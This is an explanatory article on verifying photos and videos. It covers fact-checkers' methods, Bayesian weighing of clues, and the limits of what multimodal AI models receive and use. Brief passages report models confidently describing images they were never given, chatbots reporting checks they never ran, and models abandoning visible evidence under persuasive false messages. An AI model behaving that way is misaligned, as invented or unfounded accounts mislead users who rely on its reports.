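# Verifying claims about images and video that AI systems cannot fully inspect

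## What does a claim about a photo or video assert, and how do people check it?

Media verification means finding out where a photo or video came from and whether it shows what the person sharing it says it shows. Journalists and fact-checking organisations do this by hand, and they already had plenty to check before AI. People now also paste pictures into multimodal models, which are AI models that accept images or video as well as text, and ask whether the pictures are real. "Real" covers several separate questions, and evidence that settles one may have no bearing on another.

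Take an invented post about an invented town in northern England. A fifteen-second video shows brown water running down a shopping street, past a church with a square tower. The caption reads: "Kelderby, 9 October 2026. The river has burst its banks. So much for the new flood wall." Anyone who shares this post asserts, or at least implies, the following:

- A camera recorded the video.
- Nobody has since altered what the recording shows.
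- The recording comes from Kelderby on 9 October 2026.
- The water in the street is there because the river burst its banks.
- The flood wall failed.

Any of these can be true while another is false. The video could be an untouched recording of a flood in another country five years ago, in which case only the caption is wrong. It could come from the right street on the right day but show a burst water main. It could show the flood that the caption describes, even though the wall kept a metre of water out of the rest of the town. Or somebody could have made the clip with a video generator on an evening when the river really had flooded the high street. Proof that the clip is artificial would remove it as evidence for the flood but would not show that the street was dry.

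The usual names for false media depend on which assertion fails. Miscaptioned media, which research papers often call "out-of-context", are genuine images or videos presented with a false account of what they show, or where or when they were recorded. Manipulated media are recordings whose content someone altered after capture. Generated media come wholly from an AI system, so no camera recorded the scene. *AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the images and videos in fact-checked claims, includes a miscaptioned photograph of the Marina Bay Sands resort in Singapore, passed off as a hotel in Nakuru, Kenya, and a manipulated picture of a flooded subway with a shark added. The survey uses "context manipulation" for a false account of an image, even if the false caption is written across the picture. It uses "content manipulation" for an alteration that supports the false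 claim and passes for part of the original image, or for an image that AI synthesised to support the claim. Retouching that only makes a picture prettier does not count as content manipulation.

A post can be wrong in more than one way. In October 2026, people shared a video of a mushroom cloud as evidence of Ukrainian military losses. According to Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026), the clip was AI-made and had been circulating since 2025, and either finding alone would have been enough to discredit the post.

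Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) divide claims similarly in *VERITAS*, a collection of fact-checked claims for testing automated fact-checkers. They ask whether the picture or video is authentic, whether the claim puts it in the right context, whether the text is true, and whether the text leaves out something that would change the reader's impression. A claim's overall score is the worst of its scores for context, truth and omission. Authenticity does not directly affect that score, so a claim with a generated image can pass if the poster says the image is generated.

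Authenticity was also the property on which human annotators and the automated labels agreed least. They agreed 73% of the time on a three-way scale, compared with 97.5% for the overall score. Rothermel and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to edge cases. A camera can faithfully record a scene that actors staged. A screenshot of a web page containing an AI-generated picture is an accurate copy of the screen, but whether it counts as authentic depends on whether the claim is about the page or the picture.

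### How a fact-checker tests each part

A fact-checker with the Kelderby video would probably start with reverse image search, which finds web pages carrying the same or similar images. For a video, the checker searches for several still frames. A copy published on a news site in 2021 would refute the caption's date, and the checker would not need to look for signs of editing. If somebody had altered the footage, the older copy would also show what they changed.

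Finding nothing is much weaker evidence. The video may be new, or the search engine may never have indexed the older copy. Overlaid text, collages and screenshots make matches harder to find. Generated media have no unaltered original to find, although earlier copies of the fake may exist, as they did for the mushroom cloud. Published fact-checks give little idea of how often searches fail. Dufour and colleagues found that nearly every article that mentioned a reverse image search reported a successful one, and they suspect that fact-checkers leave out the failures.

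Next, the checker tests the claimed location by comparing the church tower, rooflines, shop signs and road markings with maps, satellite pictures and street-level photographs of Kelderby. A square tower alone is weak evidence because England has many of them, but a tower, a bank and a bend in the road in the right arrangement are unlikely to match by chance.

Such a match leaves the date open, because Kelderby may have flooded before. Weather records can help narrow it down, as can things that change, such as a shop that opened this spring or scaffolding that came down in August. Shadows can also help, because the height of an upright post divided by the length of its shadow on level ground is the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. A three-metre signpost with a three-metre shadow puts the sun at 45 degrees. In northern England on 9 October the sun never climbs above about 30 degrees,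 so that shadow would rule out the date. A shadow of the right length wouldn't prove the date, because the sun follows almost the same path on two dates each year and repeats it every year. During a real flood, cloud may leave no shadow to measure.

The checker also looks for the person who filmed the scene by tracing reposts back to the earliest upload and asking its owner for the original file, clips from just before and after, and a description of where they stood. An account that posted disaster footage from five countries in one week probably did not film any of it. Residents and the shopkeepers visible in the frame can confirm that the street was under water, and the water company or the river gauge can show where the water came from. Engineers would have to determine whether the wall failed, since fifteen seconds of video of one street could hardly show that, even if every other part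 of the claim were true.

*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports how often fact-checkers used such methods. Annotators took the dataset's 1,297 claims with images from published fact-checks. The table gives each method's share for the oldest and newest groups of claims. The columns add up to more than 100% because one check can use several methods.

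| Method | 793 claims up to May 2023 | 352 claims, August 2023 to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Written evidence | 87.5% | 84.7% |
| Reverse image search | 50.2% | 67.3% |
| Finding the source of the media | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| Analysis of the image itself | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Consultation | 30.0% | 16.8% |

The two groups have different mixes of true and false claims, so the differences between them may not reflect a change in practice. In both groups, only about a fifth of checks involved analyzing the image, while well over four fifths relied on written evidence.

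That pattern follows from where the evidence is. The file contains the pixels, the sound, the traces that cameras and editing software leave in them, and any attached data such as a capture time or a Content Credential (a signed record of a file's origin and edits). This material mainly helps show whether a camera recorded the scene and whether anyone altered the recording, but it does not always settle those questions. According to AP's *It’s International Fact-Checking Day. Refresh your AI identification skills*, nobody can always tell with complete accuracy whether an image is AI-generated. Photographing a screen makes the problem worse, because the new file is a genuine camera photograph of whatever the screen displayed, and the recapture can destroy the traces of the original fake.

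The rest of the evidence lies outside the file: earlier copies, maps, weather records, the uploader and the witnesses. The landmarks are visible in the frame, but a checker can identify Kelderby from them only by comparing them with the real place. The file alone is usually no help with miscaptioned media. Dufour and colleagues point out that the pixels of such an image typically carry no forensic signal, because nobody altered them. So the checker has to compare what different people have said about the image and work out who said it first.

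### How common each kind of false media is

Dufour and colleagues had 83 trained raters review 135,838 English-language fact-checks from the years up to November 2023, most of them from 2016 or later, and record what type of media each false claim relied on. In recent years, about 80% of the claims relied on media. Video grew more common from 2022 and came to feature in more than 60% of the claims with media.

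The finer categories cover only still images. False context was the most common kind of manipulation in every period with enough data, followed by pictures that merely displayed a false written statement, and then by altered or synthetic content. In most of the false-context cases, the misleading caption was written on the picture itself, so anyone who reshared the image also reshared the caption. AI-generated images were a tiny share of content manipulations until early 2023, but by the end of that year they were nearly as common as conventional photo edits.

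Those proportions are now out of date. In Rothermel and colleagues' data, AI-generated media had risen above 25% of claims by the last quarter of 2025. In *What's the harm?* (2026), the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact puts AI-generated false content at nearly a quarter of everything it checks.

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), whose network of fact-checkers covers the EU and Norway, gets lower figures. EDMO (2026) counted 252 AI cases among 1,605 fact-checks for December 2025, or 16%, a record at the time. The share was 18% in July 2026, according to Jornal Económico's *Desinformação criada com recurso à IA volta a aumentar* (2026), and 15% in September, according to EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026). AI-generated content about floods in Nepal and Tibet was among that month's five most widely circulated false stories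 in Europe. The network collects its numbers through a monthly questionnaire to members, its representative said in an interview with the EESC, an EU advisory body. The total number of fact-checks includes articles about claims with no picture, which lowers the percentage.

None of these newer figures compares generated media with miscaptioned media. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report*, an automated tally of published fact-checks, allows a rough comparison. For January to May 2026, it lists 1,124 claims under two labels for old or out-of-context media, and 880 under the labels for AI images, AI videos and deepfakes. Software sorted the claims and the labels overlap, so the size of the gap is unreliable, but the counts suggest that miscaptioning remains at least as large a problem as generation. Tuquero (2026), in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*,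 likewise found that false imagery about the war was often either AI-generated or old footage that people presented as new.

All of these figures count only what fact-checkers chose to check. In Dufour and colleagues' data, the number of separate fact-checks per AI image rose sharply in early 2023, around the time an AI image of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral, and soon fell back to the level for ordinary photo edits. Some of the apparent surge in AI fakes therefore came from increased attention to them. The counts also miss some AI images, because the raters recorded an image as AI-generated only where the fact-check identified it as such.

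### How far one clue should move a verdict

Most of the tests above make a claim more or less likely without settling it. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change. Its simplest form uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

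Suppose one in five storm videos from unknown accounts really comes from the place and date in its caption. The prior odds that the Kelderby video's caption is right are then 1 to 4. The checker runs a reverse image search and finds no earlier copy. If the caption is right, that result is almost certain, say 99%. If the caption is wrong, the search might still miss the older copy 33% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.33 = 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%, so the caption is still more likely wrong than right.

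If the search had found a copy with an earlier date, the ratio would have been 0.01 / 0.67, or 1 to 67, and the odds would have dropped to 1 to 268. (The 1% allows for web pages with wrong dates.) Finding an earlier copy is therefore close to decisive, while finding none is only weak evidence.

Now the checker matches the church and the street to Kelderby. Say this match is six times as likely if the caption is right as if it is wrong. The ratio isn't higher because old footage of the same town would match too. The odds become 18 to 4, or 82%. Multiplying these ratios is valid only if each one takes account of the evidence before it. For example, two witnesses who got their information from the post add no evidence beyond it.

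The result also depends heavily on the starting odds, which are hard to know. Rothermel and colleagues found that only about 0.3% of published fact-checks concern a claim that holds up as presented. A checker who started from that figure would end at about a 5% probability that the claim holds up, after the same search and landmark match. But fact-checkers select claims that already look doubtful. A picture somebody pastes into a chatbot out of curiosity has not been through that selection, so 0.3% would be far too low a starting point for it.

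## What does an AI model receive when it is given an image or a video?

A fact-checker who downloads the fifteen-second Kelderby video can step through all 450 frames, enlarge a shop sign and read any data the phone attached to the file. A multimodal model usually receives much less, such as a shrunken copy of a picture or a few stills from a video. The amount depends on the model and on settings most users never see. The limits below come from developers' documentation as of autumn 2026. They mostly describe the API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. A chat app built on the same model may treat files differently.

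### From file to tokens

Most pictures have lost detail before anyone uploads them. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, saves space by dividing a picture into small blocks and rounding off the fine variation within each one. Messaging apps and social networks often compress the picture again when somebody sends or posts it, so the rounding errors add up. Anthropic's guide to image input for its Claude models, *Vision*, says that repeated compression makes the models perform worse.

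The upload then removes any data attached to the pixels. Claude receives no metadata, such as the capture time, camera model or location. OpenAI likewise tells developers that its models don't process metadata or original file names. A Content Credential inside the file would therefore not reach the model unless separate software read it and passed on the result. Users can type in the capture time, but the model can't check it against the file's metadata.

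The system may then resize the image. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards take images up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side, and older ones up to 1,568, with a further cap on total area. By default, the system scales down anything larger. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra normally keeps an image at its original size up to about 30 million pixels, but software can request a smaller copy to save money.

The system then divides the picture into square patches, 28 pixels a side for Claude and 32 for GPT-6 Astra. It turns the patches into tokens, the units of input a model processes. A text token is a word or part of one, while an image token is typically a list of numbers that the network's vision encoder computes from the pixels. For Claude, a picture of 1000 × 1000 pixels is 36 patches wide and 36 high, which makes 1,296 tokens. Every token costs money and takes computing time, so developers limit the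 size of images.

Resizing damages small details most. Suppose a photo of the Kelderby street measures 3840 × 2160 pixels (4K), and the letters over a distant shop are 12 pixels tall. A capital E needs at least five rows of pixels, for three bars and two gaps, and legible text usually needs more. The table shows how resizing affects those letters. The Claude sizes are Anthropic's figures, and the GPT-6 Astra sizes follow from OpenAI's rules.

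| Model and setting | Size after resizing | Height of the 12-pixel letters | Smallest original letters that keep five rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, original detail (default) | 3840 × 2160 | 12 pixels | 5 pixels |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2576 × 1449 | 8.1 pixels | 7.5 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, high detail | 2104 × 1184 | 6.6 pixels | 9.1 pixels |
| Older Claude models | 1456 × 819 | 4.6 pixels | 13.2 pixels |
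| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 512 × 288 | 1.6 pixels | 37.5 pixels |

An older Claude model could not read the shop's name from this copy, in which each pixel replaces about seven in the original. Merging pixels also blurs the fine noise that forensic software examines. The user can easily fix the first problem by cropping the sign out of the original photo and sending it as a second image, small enough not to be resized.

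### Frames and sound

A video loses far more information than an image before it reaches the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists video and audio as unsupported. Anthropic's guide covers only still-image formats, and Claude uses only the first frame of an animation. Software therefore has to extract stills from a video and send those. The model receives information about the sound only if another program transcribes or describes it.

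Google's Gemini models accept video and sound. By default, Google's system takes one frame per second and reduces the sound to a single channel at 1 kilobit per second, a small fraction of what a phone call uses. This may remove faint background sounds, such as a foreign police siren that would reveal the location.

Ten minutes of video at 30 frames a second contains 18,000 frames. A model given one frame a second receives 600 of them, or 3.3%. Developers accept this loss because sending every frame can exceed a model's token limit. According to Google's *Media resolution* page, Gemini 3 and 4 models use 70 tokens per video frame by default, so all 18,000 frames would need 1.26 million tokens, too many for a model with a one-million-token limit. A still image gets 1,120 tokens, sixteen times as many, so a sign that Gemini could read in a photo may be illegible in a video frame. For videos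 with a lot of text, Google recommends a setting that uses 280 tokens per frame.

Now suppose somebody has spliced 0.4 seconds of other footage, or twelve frames, into the video at a random point. With samples one second apart, the chance that one of them lands inside the splice is 40%. The other 60% of the time, the model receives no trace of it. For a splice lasting *d* seconds and a rate of *f* samples a second:

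chance of missing the splice = 1 − *d* × *f*

The chance of missing a splice falls to zero once *d* × *f* reaches 1, so a system needs at least 2.5 frames a second to be sure of catching a 0.4-second splice. At one frame a second, it would miss a single altered frame 97% of the time.

A report that the video contains no splice is therefore weak evidence. Even if the model recognised every splice it received, the likelihood ratio in favour of an unspliced video would be only 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. A user who started with a 50% probability that the video was unspliced should raise it to about 63%.

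Developers can set a higher frame rate. Google also offers an "agentic" mode on some Gemini models, which lets the model choose which stretches of the video to load, at what frame rate, and whether to load the frames, the sound or a transcript. Doshi and Lučić (2026), in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, acknowledge that one frame a second easily misses split-second changes, and say the mode can resample interesting stretches at a higher rate. They report up to 88% fewer tokens and up to 7% better accuracy, though PPC Land, a trade publication, notes that the two figures come from different tests. The mode should help when the user asks about a particular moment. It may help less with a hidden splice, because the model has to choose the right stretch before there is any sign of a problem there. A model that loads only the transcript will also miss accents and background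 noise.

### Evidence that arrives but goes unused

A model can receive the relevant part of a picture and still answer as if it were not there. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured this by damaging the part of the image that a question was about. For "Is there a spoon in the image?", software located the spoon and blurred it. Where it found no clear region, it blurred the whole picture. Zhang then compared the model's probabilities for the next word of its answer with the clear and the blurred image, using a measure named the Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI):

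VSI = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / p′(w)]

Here p(w) is the probability of word w with the clear image, p′(w) is its probability with the blurred one, and the sum runs over all possible words. A VSI of zero means the blur did not change the probabilities. If the blur lowers "yes" from 90% to 85% and raises "no" by the same five points, the VSI is about 0.01. Zhang counted values below 0.05 as insensitive.

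Zhang tested six openly available models on three sets of questions. Depending on the model and the question set, between 40% and 97% of cases were insensitive. That range overstates the problem, because many of the answers were correct and the rest of a picture sometimes reveals the answer. But Zhang also shows six cases that three of the models all got wrong with more than 99% confidence, so the stated confidence would not have warned a user of the errors. In these cases, the models answered that plainly visible objects were absent or got colours wrong, and blurring the relevant region barely changed their probabilities.

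The visual information did get into these models. For 83 insensitive cases, Zhang trained a simple classifier on the output of each model's vision encoder, and it could tell blurred images from clear ones 72% to 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet the model's most likely next word changed in only 2% to 11% of the same cases. When Zhang covered up a patch instead of blurring it, the insensitive share was nearly the same, about 42% for the one model in that comparison. This suggests that the answers didn't stay the same merely because a blurred bus still looks like a bus. The six models are fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

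Text that accompanies an image can also override it. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, built a test named ConText-VQA from multiple-choice questions about photographs. They started with 2,000 questions and kept the 920 that all eleven models in the study answered correctly. For each question, they picked the most tempting wrong answer and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write messages arguing for it. One version repeated the false answer, one gave a specious argument, one claimed expertise and one appealed to emotion. The models then answered again, given the same image along with these messages.

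After one such message, average accuracy dropped by 48.2%. Results varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro still got 84.6% right, while GPT-4o-mini got only 16.3%. GPT-4o's accuracy mostly held up against the arguments but fell to 26.4% when the message merely insisted on the false answer. Adding an instruction to examine the image carefully raised the four commercial models' averages by only 4 to 9 percentage points. Current systems may do better, because Zhang and colleagues had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and newer models have since replaced most of those they tested.

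The false messages in ConText-VQA were more forceful than most captions, but they contradicted things anyone could see in the photo, such as whether a bird was flying. A caption that gives the wrong year for a flood may contradict nothing visible, so a model that accepts false claims about visible details is unlikely to reject the caption.

### Descriptions of images that never arrived

Some models describe a picture even when they have received none. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about images in 20 subject areas and sent them to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without attaching the images or saying that they were missing. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Adding the kind of instructions that test-makers commonly use raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them. The invented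 details included car number plates, expiry dates and medical diagnoses.

This could happen to anyone whose upload fails. A person who asks about the Kelderby video might get a fluent description of brown water and a church tower that the model had put together from the caption. The description would agree with the caption because the caption was its only source. (Chatbots have similarly reported checks they never ran.)

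A model can score well on a standard image test without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues gave four leading models six widely used tests without the pictures, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% without seeing the X-rays. The wording of the questions and the patterns in the answers provided enough information to answer correctly this often.

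Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training. A model learns by reducing its average error on questions with known answers. If Q is the question, V the image and A the answer, the lowest error it can reach by using the image is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty left about the answer once both are known. If it ignores the image, the lowest error is H(A | Q). The difference is the most that training can reward it for looking:

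H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

If 95% of the fire engines in the training pictures are red and the rest are yellow, looking at the picture reduces the model's uncertainty about their colour by at most 0.29 bits per question on average, compared with one bit if the two colours were equally common. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the model never learns to say that a picture is missing.

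Ahmed and colleagues showed ten openly available models blank images and pictures unrelated to the question. The models answered as if they had the right picture in 45% to 88% of cases. After training on examples in which the correct response to such images was to decline, the rate fell to between 3% and 18%. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong pictures of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. Compared with human labels, the automated judge seems to have overcounted failures, so the true rates are probably lower.

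The training also made the models refuse some questions about valid pictures. In four training runs of one model, the rate of such refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25%. After learning only to turn down unanswerable questions about valid pictures, the model answered as if it had the right picture in 77% of cases with blank or wrong images, up from 45% before any training. The training apparently has to include blank and mismatched images.

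Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage Probes* that this failure, answering without an image, leaves a detectable pattern in a model's internal activity. They suggest it happens because the model forms something like an internal picture of what the question implies, or because it follows biases in the text. Their method needs access to the model's internals, which chatbot users don't have.

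### What no file contains

Even a model that received and used all of the original Kelderby file could not determine from it whether the clip had appeared online before, who filmed it or whether the flood wall had failed. A capture time in the metadata would help only if the phone's clock was right and nobody had edited the entry since.

A model's answer may fail because the information never reached the model, because the model received it but didn't use it, or because no file contains it. The answer may read the same in each case, but the remedies differ. If the model says it can't read a sign, a crop from the original may be enough. If it misses a splice, a higher frame rate may reveal it.

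A user can check whether a model is using the picture by asking the same question in a new conversation with the relevant part covered, or with no picture at all. Asadi and colleagues propose a similar comparison as a routine test. If the model describes the same shopfront with and without the image, the description probably came from the text. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence when the question has only two or three plausible answers, because the model could have guessed correctly both times.

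The model can learn the history of the clip and the state of the wall only from a search or from the user. A better copy or closer inspection would not reveal either.

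## Can a model spot a false caption from the image and text alone?

A model can check whether a caption fits what a picture shows without knowing the picture's history. For example, it can reject the caption "Kelderby high street under water" without a web search if the photo shows a dry car park. Researchers test this ability by giving a model one image and one caption and asking whether they belong together. Some models now score above 90%, but part of that success comes from how researchers built the tests. Some false captions also fit their pictures perfectly, so this check would miss them.

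### Measuring how well a caption fits

Many of these programs use CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images from the web and the text that came with them. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Training made the embeddings of an image and its own text point in similar directions. To score a new pair, a program computes the cosine of the angle between the image embedding *u* and the text embedding *v*:

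similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line divides by their lengths. A score of 1 means the embeddings point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. A photo of a flooded street should score higher with a caption about a flood than with one about a wedding.

Training a detector takes thousands of labelled examples, far more than fact-checkers could easily supply. For *NewsCLIPpings*, Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) made their own by swapping photos. They took captioned photos from the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post, and used software to find another news photo that suited each caption. The software looked for either the same person on a different occasion or a similar scene. For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake, it found a photo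 of a highway wrecked by an earthquake in Chile. Each caption appears twice, once with its own photo and once with the wrong one, so a program can't get the answer from the caption alone. Luo and colleagues also removed easy swaps until CLIP, given a caption and both photos, picked the right one only half the time.

They then showed 200 pairs to paid workers, told them not to use search engines, and asked, "Could this image belong to the given caption?" The workers said yes to 96% of the true pairs and 65% of the false ones. A worker's "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.96 / 0.65, or about 1.5, so it is weak evidence that the pair is genuine. Some of the wrong answers were arguably right, since a well-chosen substitute image could have belonged to the caption. A version of CLIP that Luo and colleagues trained for the task did about as well as the workers, at 66% overall.

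Later programs did much better, partly because even the best substitute in a collection of news photos usually fits the caption a little worse than the original does. Luo and colleagues had evened out the similarity scores from a smaller CLIP model, but a larger version could still detect the difference. In *Similarity over Factuality*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) gave a simple classifier only the larger model's similarity score, and it got 80.7% right.

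*SNIFFER* (Qi, Yan and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to do the task with a general multimodal model. It started from InstructBLIP, which accepted nearly every image-caption pair and rejected only 4.6% of the false ones. After training on news captions and then on swapped pairs, the model got 83.1% right from the image and caption alone, and 88.4% with an image-recognition service and web pages. Without special training, GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading multimodal model, scored 75.5% on a sample of 400 pairs. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

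### False captions that people wrote

People who miscaption a photo usually start with the picture and write something false about it, rather than searching an archive for a picture to suit an existing news caption. *VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) collects such cases from the fact-checkers at Snopes and Reuters. One photo, taken in 2015, shows the grounds of a music festival covered in rubbish. The false caption dates it to June 2022, after a speech by the climate activist Greta Thunberg.

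The dataset has 1,000 pairs: 338 photos with true captions, 338 with false captions that people had spread, and 324 true captions with a wrong photo from an image search. Papadopoulos and colleagues removed words such as "supposedly" and gave the true and false captions the same sentence structure, so that wording wouldn't reveal the label.

For their 2024 paper, Papadopoulos and colleagues compared the similarity scores in the two datasets. The table gives the medians.

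| Pair | NewsCLIPpings | VERITE |
|---|---|---|
| Photo with its true caption | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| True caption with the wrong photo | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Photo with a false caption about it | not included | 0.29 |

A false caption fits a photo nearly as well as the true one, because its writer typically keeps the visible subject and changes a name, date or event. Two models trained on swapped image-caption pairs were only 51.2% and 51.8% accurate at telling these captions from true ones, where guessing would give 50%, even though they also had material from web searches.

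The simpler program accepted 89.9% of the true captions and 87.6% of the false ones. Its acceptance therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.03, which would raise a 50% probability that a caption is true to 50.7%. Better training data can help. In the *VERITE* paper, Papadopoulos and colleagues raised accuracy 9.2% by adding training examples that paired news photos with misleading captions people had written on Reddit.

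*COSMOS* (Aneja, Bregler and Nießner, 2021) changed the task by supplying two captions for each image. The program draws a box around the part of the image that each caption describes. It then divides the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, and separately scores how similar the captions are in meaning. If the overlap is above 0.5 and the similarity is below 0.5, the program labels the image out of context. It classified about 85% of 1,700 test images correctly.

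The method can't detect when two captions make the same false claim, and Aneja and colleagues warn that a "not out of context" result doesn't show whether either caption is true. It also requires someone to have found a second caption, which is already outside evidence.

### Recent scores

The two-caption approach has a further weakness. Martins Frade, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026), in *MultiCaption*, searched the out-of-context pairs in COSMOS for expressions that fact-checkers use in denials, and found at least one in 56% of them. If one caption reads "This photo is not from France" and the other "Protest in France", a program can detect the conflict without looking at the photo. (Their list was broad and included words such as "since", so not every match was a real denial.)

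They kept denials out of their own dataset, which has 11,088 pairs of claims about the same image or video, in 64 languages. Mistral, a small language model, judged whether the claims in each pair contradicted each other, using only English translations of the text and no pictures. Training on the dataset raised its accuracy from 64% to 91%. Such a program would be useful to a fact-checker who already knows the true story of a photo. If the fact-checker doesn't know it, the program can show that two accounts conflict but not which one is false.

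Khatiwada (2026), in *NEPOOC-M*, gives an unusually frank account of a shortcut. The dataset has 545 images, mostly from Nepali fact-checks, each with one true and one false caption. Khatiwada measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged captions that are false, with recall *R*, the share of false captions that the program flags:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

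The best program with access to the images scored 94.56%, averaged over the true and false classes, and a program that read only the captions scored 94.65%. Punctuation mostly explained these scores. Nearly 98% of the true captions ended in a full stop or its Nepali equivalent, compared with 11% of the false ones, and a simple classifier using punctuation and similar features reached 92.5%. When Khatiwada removed the punctuation and retrained the two main programs, both dropped to about 73%.

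Khatiwada also gave the finished image-and-text program black or mismatched images, and at most one of its 228 answers changed. The program was barely using the photos, but a reader who saw only the original score might have concluded that it was comparing Nepali news photos with their captions.

*MiD-VLM* (Prasad and Chakravarthi, October 2026) reported an even higher F1 of 0.9679 on DGM4+, a collection of about 5,000 image-caption pairs in which a false caption either tells a substantially different story or changes some descriptive details. The system feeds the output of two image encoders, one of which also encodes the caption, into the multimodal model Qwen2-VL-7B. Training adjusted only 0.12% of that model's parameters and took about six minutes.

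The score comes from a validation split, a set of pairs that researchers hold back from training to monitor progress. Prasad and Chakravarthi also used that split to choose the best of five rounds of training, because they did not have the labels for the final test. This choice probably raised the score only slightly, since the last three rounds all scored between 0.965 and 0.968.

A better reason for caution is that about 60% of the pairs are false, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.75. The validation pairs also come from the same collection as the training pairs, so any habit in how its makers wrote false captions would help the system on both. Prasad and Chakravarthi give no caption-only score that could reveal such a habit. Their system was also supposed to mark the misleading words, but it marked none in 207 of the 446 false captions. They suggest that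 it lacks the fine detail needed to connect individual words to parts of the image, but reliance on a shortcut, such as wording habits, could produce the same result.

Another way to check whether a detector relies on shortcuts is to test it on unfamiliar material. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection via Variational Domain-Invariant Learning with Test-Time Training*, trained a detector on labelled NewsCLIPpings pairs from two news outlets and tested it on the other two. The detector also adapted to the new outlets using unlabelled pairs from them. Its accuracy ranged from 72% on the BBC to 82% on USA Today. On average, this was about two points lower than when it had labelled examples from all four outlets. Without the adaptation during testing, accuracy fell by about two more points.

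That is a modest loss, but the same software had made the false pairs for every outlet. When the method of making false pairs changed, the similarity score from Papadopoulos and colleagues lost more accuracy, falling from 80.7% on NewsCLIPpings to 70.9% on the wrong photos in VERITE.

### One input with two histories

Better datasets would remove these shortcuts, but some captions would still be impossible to judge from the image and text alone. Suppose a Kelderby resident photographs the flooded high street in 2019 and posts the picture with the words "Kelderby this morning". The caption is true. In October 2026, another account posts the same file with the same words, and now the caption is false. A model that receives only the image and caption has no basis for treating the two posts differently, and if it gives both captions the same verdict, it is wrong about one. A larger model would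 not help, because the difference between the posts is not in the input.

Writing the year into the caption changes little. Take the 2019 photo with the caption "Kelderby flood, 2026". If nothing in the frame dates it, the photo is about as probable under one year as under the other:

P(photo | taken in 2026) / P(photo | taken in 2019) ≈ 1

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If 30% of such posts are honest, a program can do no better than call them all false, which would be right 70% of the time. It could also report a 30% chance that the post is honest, which would be accurate for posts like this one as a group but would reflect no information about this particular photo.

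Such cases are common in the news. Qi and colleagues point out that photos of public figures speaking at different events are mostly similar close-ups, so the image alone can hardly show which event it comes from. Luo and colleagues found false pairs they called "unsolvable", in which the caption could plausibly fit any picture of the person it named. They filtered out many of these captions to make the test fairer, so scores on NewsCLIPpings don't cover some of the cases where the image and caption alone cannot settle the claim.

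### When clues break the tie

A shop sign, a car or a politician's face may show where or when a photo was taken, and a multimodal model recognises far more of these clues than most people do. Swapped news photos usually contain enough clues for a knowledgeable viewer to spot the false caption. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, 31 of the 100 false pairs fooled all five workers who judged them. The researchers estimated that 67% of those 31 could be solved by someone who recognised the people and had other background knowledge, which leaves only about ten of the 100 that more knowledge might not have solved. Qi and colleagues gained about five percentage points by giving their model the names of people and things that an image-recognition service had found in the picture.

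Old photos presented as new are harder to detect, because only some clues help. A shop that opened in 2024 would prove that a photo isn't from 2019, but a shop open since 1990 is consistent with both years. To show that the Kelderby photo is too old for its caption, the model has to find something that had disappeared by October 2026, such as a shop that closed in 2023, and have information about when it disappeared. Few web pages are likely to record that for a small town, and the model's training data may end before the change. Khatiwada makes a similar point about Nepal, where judging a caption often takes local knowledge that models trained mainly on English-language news may lack. The sign may also have become illegible when the system resized the image.

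The model may instead have memorized the photo and its original caption during training. That could settle the claim, but it is evidence from outside the image and text, like a search result without a page the user can check. Memorization can't help with a photo that first appeared after training ended. It may also inflate scores on older test sets such as VERITE, because the fact-checks behind them have been online for years.

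A visible contradiction can refute a caption, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the caption is true. If a model finds a contradiction in a quarter of false flood captions and in no true ones, then finding none is only about 1.3 times as likely with a true caption as with a false one (1 / 0.75).

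## How much does searching the web for evidence help?

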